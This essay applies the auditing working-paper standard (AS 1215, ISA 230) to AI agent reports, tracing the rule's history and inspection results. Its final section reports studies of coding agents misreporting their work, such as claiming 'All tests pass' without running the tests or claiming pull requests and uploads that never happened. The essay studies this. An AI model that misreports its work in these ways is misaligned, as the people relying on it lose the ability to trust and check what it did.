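# The audit working-paper standard applied to AI agent reports

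## What does the experienced-auditor rule require, and where did it come from?

Working papers, also called audit documentation in auditing standards, are the written record of the procedures an auditor performed, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. When an accounting firm audits a company, the public sees only the auditor's report, a short opinion on whether the financial statements present the company's position fairly. The working papers are a much larger private file. They include memoranda, schedules of figures, correspondence, letters in which banks or customers confirm a balance, and the audit program, a list of the steps the auditor planned to take.

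Many of the people who read an audit file had no part in the work. Congress established the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, to oversee the audits of American public companies. The PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, *AS 1215*, lists likely readers in its third paragraph. An auditor new to the engagement studies last year's file to plan this year's work. Supervisors read what their staff prepared. Quality reviewers check how the team reached its significant conclusions and whether the evidence supports them. If the company changes auditors, the new firm may review the old firm's papers. Inspectors from the firm or a regulator may also review them, as may, occasionally, advisers to the audit committee or to a party in an acquisition. Some of these people read the file long after the audit, when the staff who did the work have left.

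A person who delegates a task to an AI agent is in a comparable position. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, with little or no instruction at each step. Suppose a finance manager asks one to find duplicate payments among a year's supplier invoices. The agent queries the ledger, writes a script that matches invoices, opens some of the scanned originals, drops a few candidate pairs and finishes with a message that it found 14 duplicates. That message is the agent report, the account of its work that an agent gives to the person who delegated the task. The software that runs the agent can also save a transcript, a step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The report may fill half a page and the transcript several hundred. Neither is quite a working paper, because a report like this gives conclusions with little of the evidence,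 while the transcript holds evidence in the order in which it turned up and leaves the reader to work out which steps support which conclusion. AS 1215 applies to auditors and doesn't mention agents, so it can be applied to agent reports only by analogy, and how good the analogy is depends on exactly what the rule requires.

### What AS 1215 requires

The auditor must prepare documentation for every engagement. Under paragraph 4, it should be detailed enough to give a reader a clear understanding of the "purpose, source, and the conclusions reached". A page of figures headed "receivables" would not be enough, because the reader also needs to know why the auditor prepared it, whether the figures came from the client's own ledger or from its customers, and what the auditor concluded from them. Under paragraph 5, the documentation should also support the auditor's conclusion on every relevant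 assertion. An assertion is a claim in the financial statements, such as that the inventory exists.

Paragraph 6 also requires the file to "clearly demonstrate that the work was in fact performed" and to show who performed it, who reviewed it and when the review took place. This requirement applies to everyone who takes part in the engagement and to outside specialists the auditor relies on, such as an appraiser who values a building.

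Paragraph 6A sets out the experienced-auditor test. The papers must contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditor did, what evidence this produced and what the auditor concluded. The reader must be able to understand the nature, timing, extent and results of each procedure. Nature is the kind of procedure, such as inspecting a document, writing to a customer, watching a stock count or merely asking a manager. Timing is when the auditor did it. Extent is how much the auditor examined, out of what total, and how the auditor chose the items. The reader must also be able to determine from the papers who did the work, when they completed it, who reviewed it and on what date.

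A note to the paragraph defines this reader as someone who understands audit work reasonably well and has studied the client's industry, including the main accounting and auditing questions that arise in it. The auditor therefore need not explain what a bank confirmation is or how oil companies commonly account for their reserves. But the auditor may not assume the reader knows anything about this engagement, such as what the finance director said on the telephone, which of two ledgers the team used, or why the team abandoned a planned test. How much the auditor writes about each matter depends on separate factors, including the risk attached to the item.

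Paragraph 10 makes the test concrete for procedures that involve inspecting documents. The papers should identify the items inspected, and the standard's examples show that this can be done briefly. For a sample of checks, the auditor records the check numbers. An auditor who examined every check above a threshold need only describe the scope and the population, as in "all checks over $10,000 from the October disbursements journal". For a systematic sample, the auditor need only record the source, the starting point and the interval, such as sales invoices from a named journal and period, beginning with number 452 and taking every 40th. In each case another auditor could find the same documents. If the auditor inspected a significant contract, the file should include a copy or an abstract.

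Paragraph 8 also requires the auditor to document any information found during the work that concerns a significant finding or issue and is inconsistent with the final conclusion, because papers containing only support for the opinion would give an outsider a one-sided picture. The auditor must also record the procedures performed in response and how the team settled differences of professional judgement. The Board set out limits to this duty in the background and basis for conclusions attached to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3 Audit Documentation*, the 2004 standard that later became AS 1215. The auditor may leave out preliminary views based on incomplete data, and apparent contradictions that rested on wrong or incomplete information, provided that the auditor resolved them by obtaining complete and correct information. These limits are sensible, but they let the auditor judge whether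 a contradiction has been resolved, and an outside reader cannot check that judgement if the file contains no record of it.

Under paragraph 12 of the standard, significant findings or issues include results that forced a significant change in the planned procedures, misstatements that the company did not correct, circumstances that made a procedure seriously difficult to apply, changed assessments of risk, and disagreements within the team about a final conclusion. A team member who still disagrees at the end should put the disagreement on record. Paragraph 13 requires the auditor to identify all such matters in one engagement completion document, which either explains each of them in full or points to the papers that do. Together, the document and those papers must be specific enough for a reviewer to understand the findings thoroughly.

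Paragraph 9 applies when an auditor learns, after the file has closed, that a procedure may not have been performed or that evidence may be missing. The auditor must then determine whether the work was sufficient and, if it was, demonstrate this with persuasive other evidence. "Oral explanation alone does not constitute persuasive other evidence", although an auditor may use it to clarify written evidence. If the auditor can show that the work was sufficient, the next step is to consider adding documentation. If not, a separate standard on omitted procedures applies. The PCAOB distrusted spoken accounts because memories fade, staff leave both the audit firm and the client, and it is very difficult to reconstruct activities months or years later. The main evidence should be a record that the auditor made at the time. A spoken account should not contradict that record, and its weight depends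 partly on the credibility of the person who gives it.

Once the deadline for assembling the file has passed, nobody may delete or discard anything from it. That deadline used to be 45 days after the release of the auditor's report and is now 14. The change narrows the opportunity for improper alteration, according to a notice giving the Board's reasons, published by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that approves the PCAOB's rules (SEC, 2024). Paragraph 16 still allows additions, but each must carry its date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. The firm keeps the file for at least seven years.

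Large audits also involve delegation, such as when another office or firm audits a subsidiary. Under AS 1215, the office that signs the overall report must retain the other auditor's working papers or have access to them, but it need not collect them all. Paragraph 19 requires it to obtain, review and keep certain documents before it releases the report. These include the other auditor's completion document with all the papers it cross-references, a list of significant risks with the responses and results, information that contradicts the final conclusions, and a schedule of misstatements. This is the closest AS 1215 comes to a rule on what a delegate must give a principal. The PCAOB says it adopted the rule as a compromise after commenters objected to the cost of shipping whole files between countries.

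### ISA 230 and the 2026 drafts

Auditors in many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. ISA 230 covers documentation. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, publishes the UK edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025), which adds a few national requirements to the international text.

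Paragraph 8 contains the same test in slightly different words. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand the nature, timing and extent of the procedures, their results and the evidence, and the significant matters that arose. Unlike the American text, the paragraph also names the "significant professional judgments" behind the conclusions. The guidance gives examples of judgements whose basis should be written down, such as a conclusion that a document is authentic after something in the audit made the auditor suspect otherwise and investigate. It also accepts that auditors cannot document every matter they consider or every judgement they make.

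Paragraph 9 of ISA 230 requires the file to record the identifying characteristics of the items tested, who did the work and when they completed it, and who reviewed it, with the date and extent of the review. The file has to show what work the reviewer looked at and when, but not every sheet needs a signature. Paragraph 10 requires a note of any discussion of significant matters with management, including what was discussed, when, and who took part. The American standard, AS 1215, differs a little on contrary information. It requires the file to contain the inconsistent information itself, whereas paragraph 11 of ISA 230 requires the auditor to document how he or she addressed the inconsistency. The results may look alike, since an auditor who explains the resolution properly will normally have to describe the problem, but AS 1215 leaves less room to document only the resolution and leave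 out the contradiction.

ISA 230 defines the reader more strictly. An experienced auditor must have "practical audit experience" and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the standards and the law, the company's business environment, and the auditing and reporting issues in its industry. The person may come from inside or outside the firm. A scholar who had studied auditing and the industry for years without ever working on an audit might satisfy the American note but would not satisfy the international definition. In other respects ISA 230 is less strict. The summary of significant matters is compulsory in the United States, but under ISA 230 the auditor "may consider helpful" such a summary. Under both standards, oral explanations can clarify what the file already contains but are not adequate support on their own.

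The FRC guidance addresses the case of a small audit in which the engagement partner does all the work alone, with no team to instruct and no colleague's review to record. The file can then be shorter, but an experienced auditor must still be able to understand it. This applies even if nobody inside the engagement needs the record, because outsiders may review it for regulatory or other purposes.

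The IAASB is revising three related standards: ISA 330 on responses to assessed risks, ISA 500 on audit evidence and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. IAASB (2026) released the drafts on 5 August. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final texts. ISA 230 is not among the three, so the experienced-auditor test is not itself being rewritten, but the package includes conforming amendments to other standards that could make minor wording changes.

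The proposals would have more effect on the evidence that a file describes. The AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, summarises them in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors now only have to consider the relevance and reliability of information. Under the proposals they would have to evaluate both, using attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity and absence of bias. Information would count as audit evidence only after the auditor had applied procedures to it. Auditors could not slant their procedures towards corroborating evidence or away from contradictory evidence. The IAASB would also stop requiring substantive procedures, which look directly for misstatements, on every material item regardless of risk, and proposes stronger documentation expectations to balance this. The proposals set no special rules for particular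 tools because the board preferred principles to a technology-specific approach, as the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains.

The American text is also stable. The version of the PCAOB's *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026 changes a cross-reference in paragraph 9 and a few words in paragraph 11, the paragraph that lets a firm document matters such as staff training centrally.

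### Where the test came from

The American rule is based partly on Section 103 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 103 directed the new Board to make audit firms prepare documentation "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached" and keep it for at least seven years. The Act does not specify who should be able to follow the documentation, and the requirement that an outside reader be able to do so came from another source.

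In September 2003 the Board held a public roundtable with companies, audit firms, investors and regulators. It decided afterwards that the profession's existing documentation standard, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 96, was not enough for the Board to meet its duties under the Act. It issued a proposal that November, received 38 comment letters and adopted the final standard on 9 June 2004.

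The PCAOB took its central test from government auditing. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, already required papers from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could ascertain "the evidence that supports the auditors' significant judgments and conclusions". The PCAOB noted that this requirement was important in government auditing because GAO auditors had long reviewed government audits in which they had taken no part. The PCAOB was also influenced by the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which recommended in August 2000 that documentation requirements be specific enough for a firm's internal inspectors and outside reviewers to assess how well a team had done its work. Under the Act, the PCAOB's own inspectors would now be among those outside reviewers, and it wanted a standard that let them understand the work.

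The PCAOB borrowed its rule from the GAO and broadened it. Under the GAO's rule, an experienced auditor had to be able to find the evidence behind the significant judgements. The PCAOB's rule also requires the file to show what the auditors did, who did it, when they finished and who checked it. A file could meet the GAO's rule with good evidence but no account of how the auditors obtained it.

Commenters disagreed about how experienced the reader should be. Some said only an engagement partner with many years of experience could understand all the work and conclusions in a file. One wanted the reader to have the knowledge that the auditor on the job would need, including knowledge of current issues in the client's industry, and another wanted the reader to match the auditor with final responsibility. The choice affects the length of every file because an auditor can leave more unwritten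 for a more expert reader. The Board added the note about industry knowledge but didn't specify a number of years or a rank.

Others complained that the proposal did not describe the quantity and content of documentation as matters of professional judgement, as the GAO's standards and the old professional standard both did. The Board declined to add such a sentence, reasoning that auditors exercise judgement in nearly everything they do and a standard need not keep repeating this. The omission was useful because an auditor with too little documentation could have cited the sentence as a defence.

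The test has barely changed since, although the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards in Effect* lists at least six later releases that amended the standard. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 3* (2004) reproduces the original text, which included the test in paragraph 6 and referred to "the person who reviewed the work". The test now has its own paragraph and refers to "the person or persons".

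### The presumption that the Board dropped

In the most contested part of its 2003 proposal, the Board proposed to adapt a rebuttable presumption from California's Business and Professions Code for its own standard. If no documentation of audit work exists, the California law presumes that the auditor did not do the work, and the auditor has to prove otherwise.

Some commenters feared that judges and agencies elsewhere would read the presumption as a rule of evidence, and they thought it improper for a professional standard to decide in advance how much weight a court should give to testimony. They also objected to combining the presumption with the limit on oral explanation. An auditor with no papers would often have only a spoken account to offer, and if that could never be enough, the presumption would often be impossible to rebut in practice. Commenters also complained that auditors would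 have to write down every conversation and passing conclusion, which would be impractical.

The Board removed the phrase "rebuttable presumption" but kept most of the substance. An auditor whose file has a gap must still produce other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation alone is still not enough. In paragraph 6, the Board changed "should" to "must", which under its definitions makes a presumptive duty unconditional. It also made clear that deficient documentation is itself a departure from its standards.

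Within an inspection, the burden stayed roughly where the proposal had put it, but the final standard changed what follows from a gap in the papers. Under the California approach, work missing from the papers is presumed not to have been done unless the auditor proves otherwise. Under the final standard, the gap is itself a violation and a reason to doubt the work. Whether the auditor actually performed the procedure has to be decided on other evidence. Similarly, if an agent's report omits a check, the report is defective, but the omission does not establish that the agent skipped the check.

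### Why a signed checklist is too little, and a full archive is something else

Auditors commonly work through an audit program and initial each step as they complete it. The old professional standard listed these programs as a form of documentation, and several commenters asked the PCAOB to do the same. The PCAOB agreed, but it considered a signed-off program to be evidence of planning and "limited evidence of the execution of audit procedures". It therefore held that auditors should generally not use one as the sole record that they performed a procedure, obtained evidence or reached a conclusion. The working papers must also contain proper documentation to support the initials.

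Suppose a working paper contains the entry "Compare shipping records with invoices around year end", with the initials J.S. and the date 14 January beside it. The reader learns what someone intended to do, who claims to have done it and when. The entry doesn't show how many shipments J.S. examined, how J.S. chose them, whether any were recorded in the wrong year, or what J.S. concluded about those. It would look the same if J.S. had examined sixty shipments or none. By analogy, an agent report that only lists steps marked as done has the same weakness, even when every mark is truthful.

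The Board's standard does not generally require auditors to retain superseded drafts, duplicates or notes of incomplete thinking, unless these contain information that conflicts with the final conclusions. Commenters asked the Board to remove the differences between its standard and the SEC's rule on retaining audit records, issued in January 2003. The Board answered that the two had different objectives. The SEC's rule requires auditors to keep documents they happen to create, including correspondence and "desk files" beyond the traditional working papers, so that investigators can find them later, whereas the Board's standard requires auditors to create certain documents.

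A saved transcript is more like the desk files than a working paper. It is valuable to an investigator and may contain every fact an experienced reader would need. Saving it preserves the record, but nobody has yet written down, for someone new to the work, what the agent examined, out of what total, what it found, and which step each conclusion rests on.

### Understanding, repeating and agreeing

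Under both standards, the test is whether a person who opens the file can understand what the auditor did, rather than whether they can repeat it or decide if they agree with it.

Reperformance means repeating a procedure to see whether it gives the recorded result. The rules on identifying items help a reader do this, since an inspector who has the check numbers can fetch the same checks. But neither AS 1215 nor ISA 230 requires that a procedure be successfully repeated for its documentation to be adequate, and some procedures cannot be repeated. An auditor who watched a stock count on 31 December, for example, cannot watch it again in June. For such an observation, the FRC guidance suggests recording the process, the people involved and their responsibilities, and the place and time. For an inquiry, the auditor may record the date and the name and job of the person who answered. A later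 reader can use these details to learn what happened, and an inspector can use them to find someone to ask, though the answer may not be the same.

A file can meet the experienced-auditor rule even if an experienced auditor would disagree with its conclusion. Suppose a file shows that the auditor tested three invoices out of 4,000, chose them because they lay on top of the pile, found no errors and concluded that revenue was fairly stated. An experienced auditor would understand this and reject the conclusion. The file meets the documentation test in paragraph 6A, but the audit fails on its evidence, which other requirements govern, including the duty in paragraph 5 to support the conclusions. Under the standard, even a good file may record disagreement, because team members who dissent from a final conclusion must write their dissent down.

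The Board's modest definition of the reader fits this interpretation. If the reader had to endorse the conclusions, the commenters who wanted a senior partner in that role would have had a strong case, because second-guessing a partner's judgement on a difficult estimate may well take a partner's experience. It takes less experience to follow what the partner did and on what evidence. A reviewer also needs to follow the work to object to it usefully. For example, a reviewer who cannot tell from the file that the sample was three invoices cannot object that it was too small.

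## How well has the rule worked in auditing?

Inspectors are the closest real equivalent to the experienced auditor in the rule, because they read a file that other people wrote and try to follow what those people did. At the largest American firms, they seldom cite the documentation standard and more often conclude that the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion. Inspectors work mainly from papers that the firm wrote about its own work, which limits what their results can show about the rule.

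### What inspectors find

Each year the PCAOB inspects every firm with at least 100 public-company clients. On 13 August 2026 it published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. Part I.A of each report lists audits in which the inspectors thought the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. Part I.B lists other breaches of the PCAOB's standards, including AS 1215, the documentation standard.

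According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), KPMG breached AS 1215 in two of the 64 audits reviewed. In one, it did not assemble a complete file by the deadline. In the other, it did not keep a letter of representation that an auditor working for it had obtained from a client's foreign unit. In such a letter, management confirms in writing what it has told the auditors. The PCAOB's (2026) report on Ernst & Young describes one breach, in which the firm left relevant working papers out of the final file. The reports on Deloitte (PCAOB, 2026) and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PCAOB, 2026) list no breaches.

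| Firm | Audits reviewed | Audits in Part I.A | Audits with an AS 1215 breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 3 | 0 |
| EY | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| PwC | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| KPMG | 64 | 8 | 2 |

Across these four firms (the Big Four), inspectors cited AS 1215 in three of 256 audits (about 1%) and placed 20 audits (8%) in Part I.A. All three documentation findings concern missing or late papers. None concerns a paper that was in the file but that an outsider could not understand, which is the failure the experienced-auditor test describes.

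These figures do not give the rate for all audits. The PCAOB chose 48 of the 64 KPMG audits because it thought them risky, and it reviewed only a portion of each. All eight of KPMG's Part I.A audits were among those 48.

The British results are harder to use for this purpose because the FRC sorts its findings by the part of the accounts concerned. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspections and rates 79% of the audits as good or needing only limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten. Inspectors had findings on impairment, the writing down of assets that have lost value, in 49% of the inspections that covered it. The FRC's table of the most significant areas has no line for documentation, so a reader cannot tell how many of these findings came from insufficient audit work and how many from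 insufficient records of that work.

Britain's professional accountancy bodies, which inspect smaller audits on the FRC's behalf, examined 118 audits by the firms that the FRC's review covers. According to the FRC, their findings mainly concerned "obtaining and documenting" sufficient evidence, and they also found incomplete documentation of conclusions. The FRC does not give the number of cases or separate failures to obtain evidence from failures to document it. The bodies rated 92% of the audits good or generally acceptable, so an audit can probably pass with some of these weaknesses.

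### Work not recorded and work not done

When inspectors find no trace of a procedure, either the auditors skipped it or they performed it and kept no record. According to the PCAOB, its inspectors read the working papers for the areas they have selected and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at additional documentation. If they still suspect one, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether the matter belongs in the report.

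The firm therefore has several chances to produce a missing paper or point to evidence elsewhere in the file. An oral explanation alone will not be enough, so an auditor who did the work but has no record of it may be treated the same as one who never did it.

The published findings do not distinguish between work a firm did not do and work it said it did but could not prove. Inspectors wrote that KPMG "did not perform any procedures" to test whether certain inventory at one client, a health care company, was valued at actual cost. That may be literally true, or KPMG may have said it had done something and been unable to prove it. Outsiders cannot find out which, because the exchanges between inspectors and firms are confidential.

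In other findings, inspectors described what the auditors did and explained why it was too little. At an energy company whose specialists had estimated its oil and gas reserves, PwC checked the assumptions behind one set of estimates by questioning the specialists, carrying out some analytical procedures and testing past production figures. Inspectors judged this insufficient. In another PwC audit, the team tested customer payments to check revenue from amended contracts. Every payment it selected had arrived before the amendment took effect, and the team had not checked whether the payments were for services under the amended contract. KPMG tested a client's access to certain assets after the year end but did nothing to establish that the client had access on the date of the accounts.

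Inspectors had to know the nature, timing and extent of the work to make these criticisms. They presumably learned much of this from the files, though the interviews may have helped. These cases are the best evidence in the reports that the rule works, because people who took no part in the audits could identify specific mistakes in them.

Companies rely on internal controls, such as a manager's review of a monthly report, and the auditor may test whether these controls work. To test a review, the auditor has to evaluate what the reviewer did, such as how a manager investigated an unexpected difference, and not just confirm that the review took place. In at least seven of the 20 Part I.A audits, inspectors found that the firm had not done this evaluation.

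### A record written by the party being judged

Inspectors often cannot tell whether a deficient audit led to wrong accounts, because they have no direct access to the client's management or books. The PCAOB explains in its KPMG report that "we have only the information that the auditor retained" and the company's public disclosures. This also makes it hard for inspectors to know whether a working paper is true. If an auditor records that she inspected 40 invoices and lists their numbers, an inspector can check that the paper is complete and fits the rest of the file, but cannot pull the invoices from the client's records.

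Inspectors can still catch false statements, as one finding shows. American audit reports often include critical audit matters, which describe especially difficult parts of the audit and how the firm dealt with them. In one of 58 KPMG audits, this passage described procedures that the firm had not performed. The PCAOB does not allege that anyone intended to mislead, and careless drafting could have produced the same text. Inspectors could presumably challenge the statement because they could compare it with the audit file. If someone had also written a working paper for the missing procedures, the file would have matched the report and the error would have been much harder to find.

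None of the three AS 1215 findings concerns papers that someone altered, backdated or invented. This is weak evidence that such conduct is rare, because routine inspection is more likely to detect a missing paper than a competent forgery. Inspection results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often auditors falsify their papers.

Generative AI may make the problem worse. The FRC reports that some firms now use it to perform audit procedures and write the documentation. Detail in a working paper used to show at least that somebody had spent time on it, but it does not show that when a language model wrote the paper.

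### Why the deadline fell from 45 days to 14

The PCAOB's most direct recent response to the risk of alteration was to shorten the time in which auditors can alter working papers without marking the changes. In March 2023 it proposed cutting the maximum period for assembling the final file from 45 days to 14, and it adopted the change in May 2024.

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) gives two reasons besides the smaller opportunity for alteration. Electronic tools let auditors assemble a file faster than they could on paper. The Board could also begin some inspections sooner after an audit, which it believed would help it improve audit quality.

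The change removes 31 days in which a team could rewrite a paper without having to mark the revision as a late addition. It does not address false papers that auditors write during the audit, or changes made before the report comes out. It also does not physically prevent anyone from tampering with a closed file. It makes more tampering a clear breach of the rules, but this helps only if someone can detect the tampering.

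The Center for Audit Quality (2023), the main body representing auditors of American public companies, supported the new 14-day deadline, provided that firms had enough time to implement it. It objected to much else in the same package, including language that it thought would expand auditors' responsibilities.

The shorter deadline is likely to strain staff, who now have two weeks for final cross-references and sign-offs, down from more than six. Many companies close their books on the same date, so a firm may have many files to finish at once. The burden is probably heaviest at firms with less capable software, since the Board's case for the shorter period depends partly on electronic tools. The deadline may also lead teams to finish their papers while the audit is still under way, which would help because people describe recent work more accurately. The 2025 inspection reports do not compare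 files closed under the two deadlines, so they cannot show whether any of this has happened.

### Papers written for inspectors

A firm that regulators judge largely on its papers has a reason to write them for regulators. Staff may spend time making a file look complete instead of questioning the client. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms This Year*, a post on an accounting trade blog, joked that firms had "figured out how to audit to the PCAOB's satisfaction once again". The joke is not evidence that this happens, but the recent results raise the question of what inspection scores measure.

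The share of inspected Big Four audits listed in Part I.A was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. EY attributes its improvement partly to several years of investment in technology, according to CFO Dive. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates than the Big Four, at 34% and 33% (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

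CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation for the Big Four's improvement. The author suspects that the PCAOB's board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, but admits that this is speculation. Had the earlier trend continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, and the article puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required staff reductions. Unlike the year before, the PCAOB published no study of the improvement, and the dates on the four reports spanned nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date.

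The statistical argument makes luck an unlikely explanation, but only if the audits were comparable from year to year. The PCAOB warns that they may not be, because it changes which audits and topics it selects. The firms may also have improved their papers more than their audits, a possibility the article does not discuss. Fuller papers would leave inspectors with fewer gaps to report even if the auditors had examined nothing more. The published results do not show whether the audits improved, the papers improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

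Regulators have answered the complaint mostly by changing what they inspect. The FRC now puts more weight on each firm's system of quality management, which the firm uses to find and correct weaknesses in its own audits. It insists that firms should not treat this system as "a set of procedural requirements to be documented and maintained". It still inspects individual audits, which it regards as direct evidence of quality in practice. In America, EY (2026) asked the PCAOB in May to modernise its inspections, and the Board launched an advisory council on the subject the same month. In August, the PCAOB (2026) announced that the council's papers cover an inspection approach informed by firms' quality control.

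This may reduce the incentive to polish individual files, but firms could start writing the records of their quality systems for inspectors too. A regulator can judge a quality system only if the firm keeps evidence of how it operates, and the FRC has already told the four largest firms to improve their evidence of monitoring and evaluation.

A good file can also do harm when the next team relies on it too much. Firms told the FRC that one common cause of poor audits was overreliance on assumed knowledge and on the previous year's work. Working papers are partly meant to help a new auditor plan, but a clear account of last year's procedures also makes it easy to repeat them after the client's business has changed.

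### Do better papers go with better audits?

Inspection scores are a poor test of the rule because inspectors judge audit quality largely from the working papers. A firm with better documentation will tend to score higher whether or not its audits are better, so the method itself produces part of the correlation between documentation and scores. A fair test needs an outcome that someone can observe without reading the papers.

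One possible measure is how often companies restate, or correct, accounts they have already published. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement, and argues that deficiencies rarely mean the accounts were wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but inspectors cannot examine the client's books, and undetected errors don't lead to restatements.

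Some deficient audits do involve wrong accounts. One PwC client had classified convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares, as a long-term liability. PwC had not tested any control over that classification and had not noticed that it broke the accounting rules. The client later found the error, independently of the inspection, and restated its accounts. The audit work itself had failed, though, and nothing in the inspectors' description suggests that fuller working papers would have prevented that.

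Restatements are also too rare to be of much use. They occur at a rate of one in 312, so a researcher would need many thousands of audits to detect even a large difference between well-documented and badly documented ones. A difference would still not prove that documentation was the cause, since careful auditors probably do better work and write better working papers. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need two things that inspection reports don't provide: similar audits under different documentation requirements, perhaps because a new rule reached some firms before others, and a measure of errors that doesn't depend on the files.

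The main argument for the rule in auditing is therefore that working papers let outside inspectors find specific faults in an audit, which they could not do from the auditor's short public opinion. It is plausible that having to write the papers also makes auditors more careful, but this evidence does not prove it. This effect should be easier to measure for AI agents, because a researcher can give an agent the same task many times, with and without the documentation requirement, and compare the results with a known answer.

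## How accurate and complete are agents' reports of their own work?

Researchers who study AI agents can compare an agent's report with the log of its commands, whereas audit inspectors usually cannot check a file against the client's books. Most of the available research concerns coding agents. These agents generally did real work, but they often claimed more for it than the log supports. Their reports also left out most of what happened, including some failures that a reader would want to know about.

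### How many reports contain an unsupported claim

The most direct measurement comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 usable reports. One author compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

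At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37%, and 100 of those reports had two or more. The true share may be higher, because claims that the records could not settle were left unresolved. But the figure counts a wrong number of files the same as a false statement that a fix is running on a live website, so it is not the share of reports that would lead someone into a serious mistake. In a separate set of cases where a user had challenged a claim, resolving the issue took a median of three further user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time.

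*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate in pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted with a written description for a reviewer. Of 23,247 pull requests from five agents, 1.7% had a badly mismatched description, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The study used a formula that scored whether the description was about as long as the change warranted, whether the agent had changed the kinds of file the description mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the type of task. On 600 pull requests that two authors had labelled by hand, the formula caught 55% of the mismatched descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not mismatched.

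The two rates differ mainly because the researchers looked for different things. The formula compares a description with the code, so it cannot detect that an agent never ran the tests it described. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) has a similar limit because it measures how closely a description's text resembles the code change. It finds that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits. Agents seem to mostly describe the changed code correctly and to make more errors when they describe whether it works.

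*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers far more sessions than the other two studies, 20,574 from 1,639 software projects, but does not give a rate per report. Tang and colleagues used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. In 23% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work. This count excludes false claims that no developer noticed. The three studies' agreement is also weaker confirmation than it appears because they overlap: Tang and colleagues included SWE-chat in their data, and Yang and colleagues used some of Tang and colleagues' annotations to find examples.

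### Work that the agent did not do

Some agents report actions that do not appear in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) also used SWE-chat in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* and checked 99 claims by hand. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only run text searches through the test files. Another agent reported that it had created pull request number 117, when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some files. A third said it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contains no upload.

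Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no supporting action for 63 of the 99 claims. They sampled only from claims that their simple matching rules had been unable to place, so this result is not an estimate for agent reports in general. It does show that an automatic check can be very unreliable, because a language model accepted 66 of the same claims and the human reader accepted only 36. The model also estimated that 35% of claims in the whole collection lacked support. Because of the disagreement, they treated that figure as a lower bound and drew no conclusions from it.

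A gap in an agent's log is stronger evidence of skipped work than a gap in audit papers, because the software records the agent's commands automatically. The gap is still not conclusive, since a developer could have run tests in another window.

Reports of actions that never happened seem to be a small part of the problem. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Only 13 (4%) misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. In one case, an agent said it had added a pop-up explanation in seven places on a website, but in one of them it had added only the line of code that makes the explanation available, and nothing on the page displayed it.

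Claims of work that is not in the code are more common among pull requests whose descriptions don't match their changes. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand and found such claims in 45% of them, and in 74% of Copilot's. Some of these descriptions may be plans that the agent wrote at the start and never updated. The researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", and maintainers accepted only 3% of Copilot's badly mismatched pull requests, both of which fit this explanation.

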